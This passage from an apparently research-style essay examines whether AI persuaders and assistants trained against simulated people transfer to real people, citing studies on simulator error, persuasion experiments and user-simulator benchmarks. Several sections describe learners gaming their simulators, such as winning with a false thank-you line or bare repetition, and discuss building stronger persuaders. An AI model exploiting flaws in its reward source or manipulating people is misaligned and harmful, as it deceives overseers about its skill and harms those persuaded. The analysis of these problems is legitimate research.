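1 − (1 − e)<sup>H</sup>

which is 0.40 in the example, so the chosen policy loses at most 0.80. That is no longer empty, but it would not reassure anyone.

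No tighter limit is possible without knowing more about the errors. Suppose a policy takes ten replies, and every real listener stays to the end and agrees, while simulated listeners have a 5% chance of hanging up at each reply. The policy scores 1 with real people and 0.60 in the simulator, which is the largest error Lobel and Parr's formula allows. This error doesn't affect a learner's choice between ten-reply policies, because it reduces all their scores in the same proportion. But it can mislead a learner that also considers shorter policies. A blunt approach that takes three replies and persuades 75% of real people scores 0.64 in the simulator, so the learner will choose it over the ten-reply approach that persuades everyone.

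The limit therefore describes the most damaging simulator with a given amount of error. Whether a particular simulator does any damage depends on where its errors occur, which e does not measure. BRBot practised Diplomacy against players that blundered in ways people don't, and it still did well against people. A sceptic can use the lemma to show that nobody has proved simulated practice will work, but the lemma is not evidence that such practice fails.

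Kearns and Singh's learner also needs an accurate model of only part of its environment, the states it has visited often enough to know well. They proved that it can always either do nearly as well as possible by staying in those states or quickly reach a state it doesn't know. Similarly, a learner that never insults anyone doesn't need an accurate model of how people react to insults, unless the simulator makes insults look attractive.

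### Errors that make no difference

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a learner can ignore. They start from a set of policies the learner might follow and a set of value functions, which give the worth of each situation. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same answer whenever the learner calculates how good a policy is one step ahead. For a conversation that earns its score only at the end, this means

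Σ π(m | h) × p(r | h, m) × v(h, m, r) = Σ π(m | h) × q(r | h, m) × v(h, m, r)

for every history h, every policy π and every value function v in the two sets. Both sums run over all messages m and replies r. Here π(m | h) is the probability that the policy sends message m, and v is the worth of the situation after the reply. The probabilities p and q can differ as much as they like, provided that the averages agree.

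Suppose 42% of real people answer message B with "ok when" and the rest with "no thanks". In the simulator, 42% reply that they would be simply delighted and the rest that they are dreadfully sorry. The simulated replies have the wrong wording and mood, and none of them matches a real one, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing. But the simulator still gets B's success rate exactly right. If it does the same for the other messages, the message that works best in the simulator will also work best with real people.

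In a longer conversation, the learner also has to understand that "dreadfully sorry" and "no thanks" mean the same. Grimm and colleagues cover this case too. If a learner sorts situations into groups and treats all members of a group alike, it cannot distinguish two models that move between the groups with the same probabilities. A language model can sort replies by meaning fairly well, so a builder could measure e on the meanings rather than the words. But this result would not protect a learner that had come to rely on flowery refusals and then met a curt one.

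Choosing well requires even less than value equivalence. The blood-donation caller could use message A, B or C, or ask a question first. Suppose simulated listeners are far too agreeable, so a message whose real chance of success is x has a simulated chance of 0.4 + 0.5x.

| Policy | Real people who agree | Simulated people who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first, then A or B | 54% | 67% |
| B for everyone | 42% | 61% |
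| C for everyone | 40% | 60% |
| A for everyone | 38% | 59% |

Every figure in the last column is wrong by at least 13 points, but the figures are in the right order. The simulator halves the advantage of asking first, from 12 points to 6, so the learner needs more simulated conversations to notice it, but these are easy to generate.

An error in one place can do more harm than this general overoptimism. Suppose all the probabilities are correct except that the simulator gives busy listeners a 0.7 chance of agreeing to A, when the real chance is 0.5. A then appears to persuade 50% of all listeners, and a caller who can't ask questions will choose it over B. This choice lowers the caller's success rate with real people by 4 percentage points, while a caller who can ask questions does no worse than before.

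Grimm and colleagues also calculated how much freedom value equivalence leaves in choosing a model. Describing how a world with 10 situations and 5 actions changes takes 450 independent probabilities. If the model has to be right about four independent value functions, whatever the learner does, their formula leaves up to 300 of the 450 undetermined. This freedom shrinks as the learner considers more policies and value functions, and if it considers all of them, only the true model is left. The objection is therefore correct that the simulator must be faithful if the learner might do anything and care about anything. But a learner that is trying to book appointments, with messages like those people already send, has a much narrower range of actions and goals.

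The usual way of training simulators makes poor use of this freedom. Training rewards a language model for predicting every word, whether or not the word affects the outcome. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best fits the data may fail to be value equivalent, even when another model of the same kind would be. They compared the two approaches on small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Using data collected from random actions, they built one model to predict what happens next and another to get the values right, then trained a policy in each and tried it in the real task. The policies from the value-based models did better, most clearly when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the same idea, notes that conventional model learning can spend effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment.

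Builders of social simulators can move partway in this direction by training on experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes language models to simulate what experimenters would find. Such training still needs results from real people. Value equivalence reduces what the simulator has to get right, but a builder can't tell whether the values are right without some record of how real conversations end.

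### Choosing from many messages with a poor judge

A simulator that ranks messages correctly most of the time is still useful, and a simple calculation shows how useful. Suppose a program writes n candidate messages with different real effects, measured in percentage points of agreement. The standard deviation σ, the typical distance of an effect from the average, is 2 points. The simulator scores each message, and the program sends the one with the highest score. The correlation between the scores and the real effects, r, is 0 if the scores are worthless and 1 if they are perfect.

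If effects and errors both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, one can write a message's real effect as

average effect + σ × (r × z + √(1 − r²) × u)

where z is the simulator's score in standard deviations and u stands for everything about the message that the simulator misses. Choosing the highest z does nothing to u, which is 0 on average. The expected gain over a message chosen at random is therefore

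gain = r × σ × E(n)

where E(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Candidates | E(n) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |

A simulator with r = 0.3 understands very little. Its scores account for only 9% (r²) of the variation in the messages' effects. Yet using those scores to choose from 100 messages still captures 30% of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve. The gain rises steadily as r increases from zero. Premise 4 of the objection is correct that better understanding means more skill, but the conclusion also requires a minimum level of understanding below which practice doesn't help, and the formula contains no such minimum.

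The number of candidates matters too. An experienced fundraiser might think of five ways to open a call and choose among them with the same r as the simulator. E(5) is 1.16, so a program that considers 100 openings gains more than twice as much as the fundraiser, without understanding people any better. But at r = 0.3, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds only 0.8 points. The program would need tens of billions of candidates to match what a simulator with r = 0.8 achieves with 100, so builders who want a highly skilled persuader will have to improve the simulator.

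A learner can also gain from a simulator that greatly overstates how much a message helps. If the simulated effects have the same spread as the real ones, 2 points, the best of 100 messages will look about 5 points better than average in the simulator. If simulated and real effects correlate at r = 0.3, that message will be about 1.5 points better in reality. This is still an improvement, though a developer who saw only the gap between the two figures would call the transfer a failure.

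These figures depend on assumptions that can easily fail. The value of σ is invented, and if messages differed by only half a point, the gains would be a quarter as large. The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, but a language model asked for 10,000 messages may write 100 and rephrase each a hundred times, which gives a gain closer to that for 100. The formula covers only the average effect of one message, not a conversation in which choices build on each other. It also assumes that r is the same across the whole range of candidates and that errors follow a bell curve. If a few messages receive scores far higher than they deserve, a wider search can find those instead of the good ones.

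### How well simulated effects match measured ones

The most encouraging estimate of r comes from survey experiments, in which people answer questions after reading a text or receiving some other treatment. Stanford (2025) reports that a language model's predictions correlated 0.85 with the measured effects, matching the accuracy of human experts' forecasts. With r = 0.85 and 100 candidates, the gain would be 4.3 points.

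*KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, gives a fuller account of the same research, as published in *Nature* in July 2026. The researchers took 70 experiments from the United States, with more than 119,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 the design of each study and profiles of invented participants, including their age, education and party, and had it answer as those people. It usually got the direction of an effect right but overestimated its size about twofold, an error that human forecasters shared. This error would badly mislead someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but not someone choosing between two messages, because doubling every effect changes neither their order nor r.

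GPT-4's accuracy might have come from published results in its training data. Stanford reports that the model was equally accurate on studies published after its training, which counts against that explanation. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and one of the researchers, Hewitt, warns that newer models are harder to vet, partly because their training data includes more recent studies.

There is a better reason to doubt that 0.85 is the right number for the formula. It describes treatments from many different experiments, while a persuader has to choose between messages with the same aim. Suppose the average effects of experiments vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a simulator predicts these averages perfectly because it knows which opinions are easy to shift. Within each experiment, the messages vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as do the simulator's scores, and the correlation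 is only 0.3. Over all the messages together, the correlation is

(16 + 0.3 × 4) / (16 + 4) = 0.86

A simulator could thus match the published figure of 0.85 and still be poor at comparing rival messages. The calculation doesn't show that this is true of GPT-4, but it does show that 0.85 is compatible with a gain of either 1.5 or 4.3 points. According to taz, GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. A blood service needs to predict that kind of behavior, since it wants donors to turn up.

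*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) reports a much lower figure for models that played particular people and predicted their reactions to social media posts. According to *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, a magazine article on the study in Revista Bula, 1,511 adults in Serbia said how they would react to 56 invented posts, and 27 language models, given information about each person, tried to predict the answers. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. A second test used only likes and dislikes and was scored with the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no answers and gives no credit for such guessing. The best models reached 0.29.

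Putting 0.29 into the formula gives a gain of 1.5 points from 100 candidates. That estimate is probably too low for choosing one message to send to everybody. Whether a person likes a post depends on their mood and on what they saw just before, but these effects largely cancel out over a thousand people. A simulator that predicts individuals badly can therefore predict averages much better. However, changing one's mind is a bigger step than liking a post, and simulators may be worse at predicting it.

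The hardest part of persuasion to simulate may be fitting the message to the person. This involves interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when message A works on busy listeners and B on sceptical ones. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, cites a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main (average) effects but only 47% of the interactions. Main effects are enough to show that B is the best message if everyone gets the same one. But the further 12 points the caller gained by asking first came entirely from an interaction, so a simulator with a high r for average effects may still teach little about which approach to use with whom.

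These correlations also come from treatments that people designed, and a learner may move on to messages unlike any of them. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested models that predict behaviour from descriptions of experimental tasks. The models had often picked up accidental patterns in the data. Under new conditions their predictions could fail completely, and sometimes reversed the true relationship, even though standard checks had not revealed a problem. A reversed relationship means that r is negative. At r = −0.3, choosing the best-scoring of 100 messages would leave the learner 1.5 points worse off than choosing at random, and choosing the best-scoring of 10,000 would leave it 2.3 points worse off.

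## When the learner exploits the simulator's mistakes

A simulator can rank ordinary messages well but be badly wrong about a few strange ones. Suppose a program writes opening lines for the blood-donation caller, and one of them thanks the listener for agreeing to come on Tuesday, when the listener has agreed to nothing. A language model playing the listener may respond as if it had agreed, because in most text a thank-you follows an agreement, and the simulator will then record a success. A real listener would be puzzled or annoyed. The learner can't tell this success from a genuine one, so it will use the line again. This is simulator exploitation, which means scoring well by using the simulator's mistakes in ways that fail on real people.

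A sceptic can accept that a simulator need not contain the skill it teaches, and that a rough simulator is often useful, but still object that the learner can exploit the simulator's mistakes. The learner searches for messages with unusually high scores, and a message can get one either because it is unusually good or because the simulator's score is wrong.

In this example, 1 candidate message in 1,000 is a glitch, which the simulator rates above all the others but which does 5 percentage points worse than the average message with real people. A search over n candidates then includes at least one glitch with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. Apart from the glitches, the simulator is the one with r = 0.8 in the earlier calculation, and σ is still 2 points. The table gives the expected gain over an average message, in percentage points.

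| Candidates | Chance of meeting a glitch | Gain without glitches | Gain with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.2 | −1.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.2 | −5.0 |

When the simulator has glitches, widening the search stops helping at around 100 candidates, and at 10,000 the program almost always sends a glitch. For a search of 10,000 to have less than a 5% chance of meeting one, only about one message in 200,000 could be a glitch. An ordinary check, in which a builder tries 100 randomly chosen messages on real people and compares the results with the simulator's predictions, would probably miss the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 would be a glitch.

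Glitches also make it harder to find the messages that would make a program an exceptional persuader. On a bell curve, about 1 message in 740 is at least three standard deviations better than average, and about 1 in 32,000 is at least four. Even if the simulator rated every other message perfectly, 43% of the messages it rated at least three standard deviations better than average would be glitches, as would 97% of those it rated at least four better. Human records would be little help in identifying the glitches, because a collection of 10,000 different messages would contain about 13 that were at least three standard deviations better than average, and probably none that were at least four.

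The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and some mistakes are much more common. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of simulated users who agree with whatever the program tells them, including its errors. A learner can exploit this by seeking the simulated user's approval and neglecting the task.

### Listeners who give in to repetition

The clearest evidence about persuasion comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that records how a person's belief changes during a conversation, and uses it to study 255 people who each had one conversation with GPT-5. In nearly all of these conversations, GPT-5 tried to change the person's mind about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" or about a decision in their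 own life. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. Among 84 people who discussed the claim about social media, 44 hardly changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs by 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back.

The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model given only its starting level of agreement. The second was a language model that also received a list of related beliefs and the connections between them. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, so that a change in one belief changes the others. For example, if the listener's belief that short videos shorten people's attention spans grows stronger, so does its belief that social media are making people stupid.

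When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments. It scores each argument for the beliefs it bears on, the side it supports and its use of reasoning, emotion or the speaker's authority. Each simulated listener is susceptible to just one of these three styles. An argument in favour of a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by

1 + f × u

where u measures how clearly the argument supports the belief, from 0 to 1, and f combines the argument's relevance with its force for this particular listener. With f = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, so a belief held with 50% probability goes to 58%. An argument against the belief divides the odds in the same way. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

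To test whether the listeners would resist a worthless argument, the researchers wrote a program that gives no reasons and just repeats on every turn that the proposition is true, or that it is false. They measured how much further the program moved each listener than GPT-5's arguments did, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ranked it against five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by how far each moved the listener in the intended direction.

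| Simulated listener | Extra movement from repetition | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | +0.076 | 2 |
| Language model with a list of beliefs | +0.098 | 1 |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6 |

In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments moved the ordinary listener from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92. A learner that practised on either of the language models could therefore have found repetition more rewarding than argument. A single fixed sentence exposed this fault, and a learner would try many more.

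The list of beliefs did not help, because nothing forced the model's answers to follow from it. The listener with the list was also the most one-sided. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, GPT-5 moved this listener from 0.01 to 0.93 when arguing in favour, but could not move it from 0.99 when arguing against.

Moore and colleagues did not try the repetition on people, so they don't know how far it would have changed their minds. The Bayesian listener resists it largely because its builders decided that reasoning, emotion and authority are what change minds. They may well be right, but then the resistance comes from the builders' understanding of people, as the builder form of the objection would predict.

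The evidence that the Bayesian listener resembles people is also limited. GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian listener's conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and about 64 for the other two listeners, both language models. But a language model may not notice faults that it shares with the listeners it is judging. The researchers also started each listener with a real person's beliefs and compared the results with those of people who had begun with similar beliefs. The average error was almost the same for all three listeners, at 0.143 for the Bayesian one and 0.145 for each of the others.

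That near tie shows the risk of choosing a simulator by its average error. Two listeners that would give in to mere repetition predicted the results of ordinary conversations about as well as one that would not, because GPT-5 argued normally in those conversations and never relied on repetition alone. The researchers leave it to later work to test whether a persuader trained on any of the three would succeed with people.

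### Customers who make the job too easy

No learner had practised on these listeners, so their faults existed before anyone tried to exploit them. The same is true of the simulated customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-5.2 handled 165 requests to an airline or a shop and succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customers. With most of the general-purpose models as the customer, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time.

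The simulated customers were easier to serve. A real customer might begin by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one would give a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of the order. Of the turns written by people, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of those written by GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

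The simulator's generosity does harm mainly because it favours some policies over others. If simulated customers always volunteer the order number, asking for it gains nothing, and a learner that is penalised slightly for each turn will learn not to ask. It would then lack the number when a real customer didn't volunteer it. Similarly, the blood-donation caller would gain nothing by asking its question if simulated listeners announced at the start that they were busy or sceptical.

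The fault is hard to remove by instruction. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, then tested it on 50 of the tasks. Some of its habits became more like those of real people, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Success rates with it also became less like those with real customers.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between real and simulated users of chatbots for coding and writing. It compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations for each task. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The paper then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding, two sets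 of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. Gemini produced too many greetings and thanks, and too few of the curt orders that real users give.

Larger models were not reliably better, and one result suggests that a simulator may be realistic only for certain tasks. Humanlm-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, matched real coders almost as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But in the customer-service study it scored 46.9 out of 100, well below the general-purpose models.

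Even a simulator that gets the average success rate right can rank policies in the wrong order. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that persuade residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrives. The first was a plain language model, the second also looked up examples from earlier conversations, and the third, also called DiPS, had learned to choose a style of persuasion at each turn. On average, simulated residents and people playing residents both agreed to leave 74% of the time. But the DiPS program came last with simulated residents, at 63%, and first with people, at 79%.

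The samples are too small to rank the programs reliably. DiPS succeeded in 44 of its 54 conversations with people, and the plain model in 42. But a developer with only the simulated results would have discarded a program that was at least as good as its rivals. After the trial with people, the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer conditions for agreeing. A van driver, for example, won't agree without a definite plan for transport. DiPS then came first in simulation too, but the researchers had improved it at the same time, so the new residents may not fully explain the change. The researchers had also needed the trial with people to learn what was wrong with the old residents.

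### Making the mistakes harder to exploit

Using several simulators is the simplest protection, because a message that exploits a glitch in one may not work on another. Almost all the benefit depends on the simulators making different mistakes. If two simulators each have a glitch on 1 message in 1,000, and their glitches are unrelated, only 1 message in a million works on both. A search over 10,000 messages would then have a 1% chance of finding one. But if they share even a tenth of their glitches, 1 message in 10,000 works on both, and the same search has a 63% chance of finding one.

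Language models have learned from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. Mehri and colleagues compared pairs of simulators, and in 30% of the comparisons the difference was below 0.10, less than half the difference between the best simulator and real coders. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the difference from real coders only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two simulators that were already alike gave a worse result than using the better one alone.

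Variety seems to help in training. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service programs and rewarded them only if the right entries ended up in a database, so a program could not earn the reward just by sounding convincing. They still saw what they call "user-simulator hacking". When a program practiced with a simulated user whose wording varied little, its results with a different simulated user first rose and then fell. Practice with a more varied user prevented the fall, though the researchers consider this only an initial step.

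*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Programs that practised with it did better than programs that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested on each of nine simulated users not used in training. This is good evidence that they learned more than the quirks of one simulator. But all nine simulated users were language models, so exploiting a mistake that language models share would have helped the programs in the test as much as in practice. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise that agreement among several simulators cannot replace testing with people.

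An explicit belief state instead makes the listener's opinion follow from a rule, so a message has to change some belief before it can earn a reward. This is how the Bayesian listener resists repetition. But a language model still scores the arguments in each message, and a learner could look for messages that the model overrates, such as an irrelevant statistic that sounds like reasoning. The rule also covers only the beliefs somebody put into the network, which average between three and four per claim. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out much of what matters between people, including trust and threats to a person's identity.

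A simulated listener that follows a tidy rule can also be harder to persuade than people are. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares people with a bot that responds rationally to the information it receives. In its last experiment, which involved real persuasion, OpenAI's o3 succeeded with 66% of people and human persuaders with 45%. Both would have succeeded far less often with the bot, although this comparison relies on estimates of what the people valued. A learner that practised on such a bot would find no weakness for repetition to exploit, but it would also have no reason to learn some of the approaches that work on people.

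Instead of improving the simulator, a builder can discourage the learner from going where the simulator is likely to be wrong. One way is to treat disagreement among simulators as a sign of unfamiliar territory and subtract a penalty for it:

adjusted score = average score − k × (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose three simulated listeners give message B scores of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, and give the false thank-you 0.90, 0.35 and 0.25. The thank-you has the higher average, at 0.50 against 0.42. With k = 0.5, its adjusted score drops to 0.175, while B's is 0.40, so the learner chooses B. If all three listeners had made the same mistake and scored the thank-you at 0.90, there would have been no penalty and the learner would have chosen it.

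A stricter method limits the learner to actions found in the records. DiPS learned this way. Its form of offline reinforcement learning estimates what is achievable from the better results among recorded actions and assigns no values to unrecorded ones. DiPS also chooses only among styles that human operators had used, which leaves little room for strange messages.

But a learner cannot ensure that a conversation stays familiar, because the other person can change its direction. The programs persuaded between 77% and 84% of people playing residents when those people behaved as Zhang and colleagues had expected, and between 47% and 60% when they made new demands or otherwise behaved unexpectedly.

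Builders can also limit how far ahead the learner imagines. At an error of 5% per reply, an imagined conversation is still on course 90% of the time after two replies, compared with the 60% calculated earlier for ten. A learner that imagines two replies, sends a message and then starts again from the real answer stays close to what people do. This reduces errors that build up over a conversation, but not glitches that work immediately, such as the false thank-you.

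A learner with a short horizon also needs an estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go in order to credit a question whose benefit comes five turns later. Taking that estimate from longer simulated conversations reintroduces their errors, while an estimate from records of real conversations is reliable only for the kinds of conversation that people have already had.

### Tactics that nobody has tried

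How much these remedies help with a new tactic depends on what is new about it. The caller's policy of asking first might be new to every blood service in the country, but the simulator could still be right about it, because only the order is new and people have often answered such questions and responded to such arguments. Similarly, a Bayesian listener could respond sensibly to evidence nobody had presented before, if the evidence bears on a belief already in the network. A learner can go well beyond its records by recombining familiar parts, as long as people react to each part in the new setting much as they did in the old one.

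The remedies don't help when the reaction is new. For example, a program might talk to the same person every day for a year, answer within a second at any hour and remember everything the person has told it. No human persuader has done this, so there are no records of how people respond. Simulators trained on the same text would all have to extrapolate, and could make the same wrong prediction. An explicit belief state would include the effect of a year of such attention on trust only if its builders had guessed at that effect and written rules for it. A two-reply horizon would be too short to capture effects that build up over the year.

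A penalty for unfamiliar territory would make the learner avoid the tactic altogether. That is safe, but it would rule out the tactic whether it was useless or the best ever devised. Suppose an excellent new message got the same scores as the false thank-you, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.25, because only one of the three simulators happened to be right about it. Its adjusted score would also be 0.175. A lower k would let the message through, but it would let the thank-you through as well. The scores alone can't be used to tell a good new tactic from a simulator's mistake, and more computing time would not change that.

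A very strong persuader may not need new tactics, so this limit on learning in simulation is less reassuring than it sounds. The AI systems in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had instructions to persuade by providing information, a strategy that earlier research had already found to work best. They competed against people who had large cash incentives and time to prepare. Such systems gained their advantage by providing more information, faster, which is an old tactic used on a scale that people can't match. A learner confined to familiar tactics could still practise choosing the right fact and presenting it at the right moment.

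The sceptic is therefore left with a narrower objection. Simulated practice can make a program better at what people already do, but showing that an unprecedented tactic works requires trying it on people. The simulators can at least help researchers choose which messages to try first, since a real trial would reveal the most about those with high average scores and wide disagreement among the simulators.

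## Results with real people, and the trials still needed to check a simulator

Developers both trained and tested persuaders such as ToMAP against language models. For a comparison of practice partners based on results with real people, we have to look at a related skill, helping someone with a piece of writing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people work with the trained copies.

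### The same assistant with different practice partners

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The simulated user was always a version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and it received a short summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant did not see. After at most five exchanges, two other language models read the summary and the conversation and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score. Because the judges, the scoring rules and the untrained assistant stayed the same, any difference between the trained assistants should come from the simulated users.

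The simplest simulator role-played a user for the whole conversation, with instructions to be brief and sometimes make mistakes. The second started with a real user's message and role-played the rest. The third added personas, such as an impatient user or one who types carelessly. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This simulator also started with a real message.

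In the study with people, each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five rounds, two unnamed assistants answered side by side, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from it. The table gives the share of choices that the first assistant in each pair won, with ties counting as half.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
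|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Practice with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that same role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw no clear improvement. Practice with the fine-tuned simulator improved results with real people, though the gain was modest, at 8 points above an even split.

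People met only one of the assistants trained with role-players, the one trained with the weakest, so the study may be unfair to role-playing in general. Suh and colleagues compared all four trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The assistants trained with the three role-players had win rates of 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% against the untrained assistant, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 68.4%. Real opening messages and personas thus closed nearly half of the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator.

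When the larger Qwen3-32B played the personas, the win rate was 63.3%, too close to the smaller model's 61.3% to count as an improvement. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger general model writes more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more of what users really write. These results are discouraging for builders who are waiting for better general models to make simulated people realistic.

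The study is a poor test of the content form of the objection because every simulator was larger than the assistant. A 14-billion-parameter model may well have been the better assistant to begin with, but nobody compared the two. The judges, which supplied the standard of good help, were larger still. Size and judging can't explain the whole result, since the role-player was the same size and had the same judges, yet people could detect no improvement in the assistant trained with it. But the simulated user in this experiment did not have to decide whether the assistant had succeeded, whereas a simulated listener in persuasion training usually does, because persuasion succeeds when the listener agrees.

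Users who want help also have little reason to resist it, so the result may not hold for people who would rather not change their minds. One comparison suggests that conversation skills gain the most. Practice with the fine-tuned simulator, rather than the simplest role-player, helped most in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. It made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who asked.

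In a comparison that bears on the data form, Suh and colleagues also trained another assistant on the same real conversations without a simulator. At each point in a recorded conversation, this assistant wrote the next reply and the judges scored it. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench favours it because the test involves writing one reply to a recorded conversation, as it had practised. In whole conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher out of 100. People did not compare these two assistants. The same records therefore trained an assistant about as well without a simulator as with one, or slightly worse, which is more favourable to the data form than the results of the driving and hotel experiments.

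The direct route would be harder to use for persuasion. A judge can tell whether a requested blog post is good by reading it. But a new argument for giving blood succeeds only if it persuades the listener, so a judge has to predict the listener's reaction to score it, which is already a kind of simulation.

### Persuading people without finding out what they think

According to premises 3 and 4 of the objection, a simulator needs an account of how people react to influence, and that account is most of what a persuader knows. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tests how much of that knowledge a persuader uses. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. In the paper, "planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to work out how to change someone's mind.

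The researchers built a game around three proposals, for example three policies on AI. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target likes some of the three things and dislikes others, and doesn't know four of the nine effects. At first it prefers C. It will switch to A if it learns two particular effects, but it will choose B if it learns all four. A good persuader therefore finds out what the target knows and values, then reveals only those two. Revealing effects at random works at most 7.5% of the time.

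In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only in response to facts. In the second, the targets were people who were assigned values and paid a bonus for choosing well according to them. In the third, the targets were people who relied on their own opinions. Each experiment had one version in which the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and another in which this was hidden. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

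| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, shown | Humans, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing the bot's role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When persuading the bot, o3 could work out which facts to reveal if it was shown the bot's knowledge and values, but it did no better than chance if it had to ask about them. It asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5.

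When people played the bot's role, o3 almost stopped asking questions, averaging 0.4 per game in the hidden version, but still won about half the time. People often told it what they were looking for without being asked. They also changed their choice in situations where the bot would not have. The researchers calculated that, given the facts revealed in each hidden game, the bot would have picked the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or human. Judged by their assigned values, people's choices were never worse than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19% of games. When two proposals looked equally good, for instance, the bot always kept its first choice, while a person could switch to the persuader's proposal without doing any worse.

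The differences between o3 and human persuaders are less certain than they look in the table. In the hidden versions with people, neither the gap between 51% and 34% nor the gap between 43% and 37% is statistically significant. The researchers had to exclude more than half the games in both of these experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the values they had assigned or estimated. The 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers also acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the bot for other reasons, such as trouble planning several steps ahead or the bot's unnatural way of talking.

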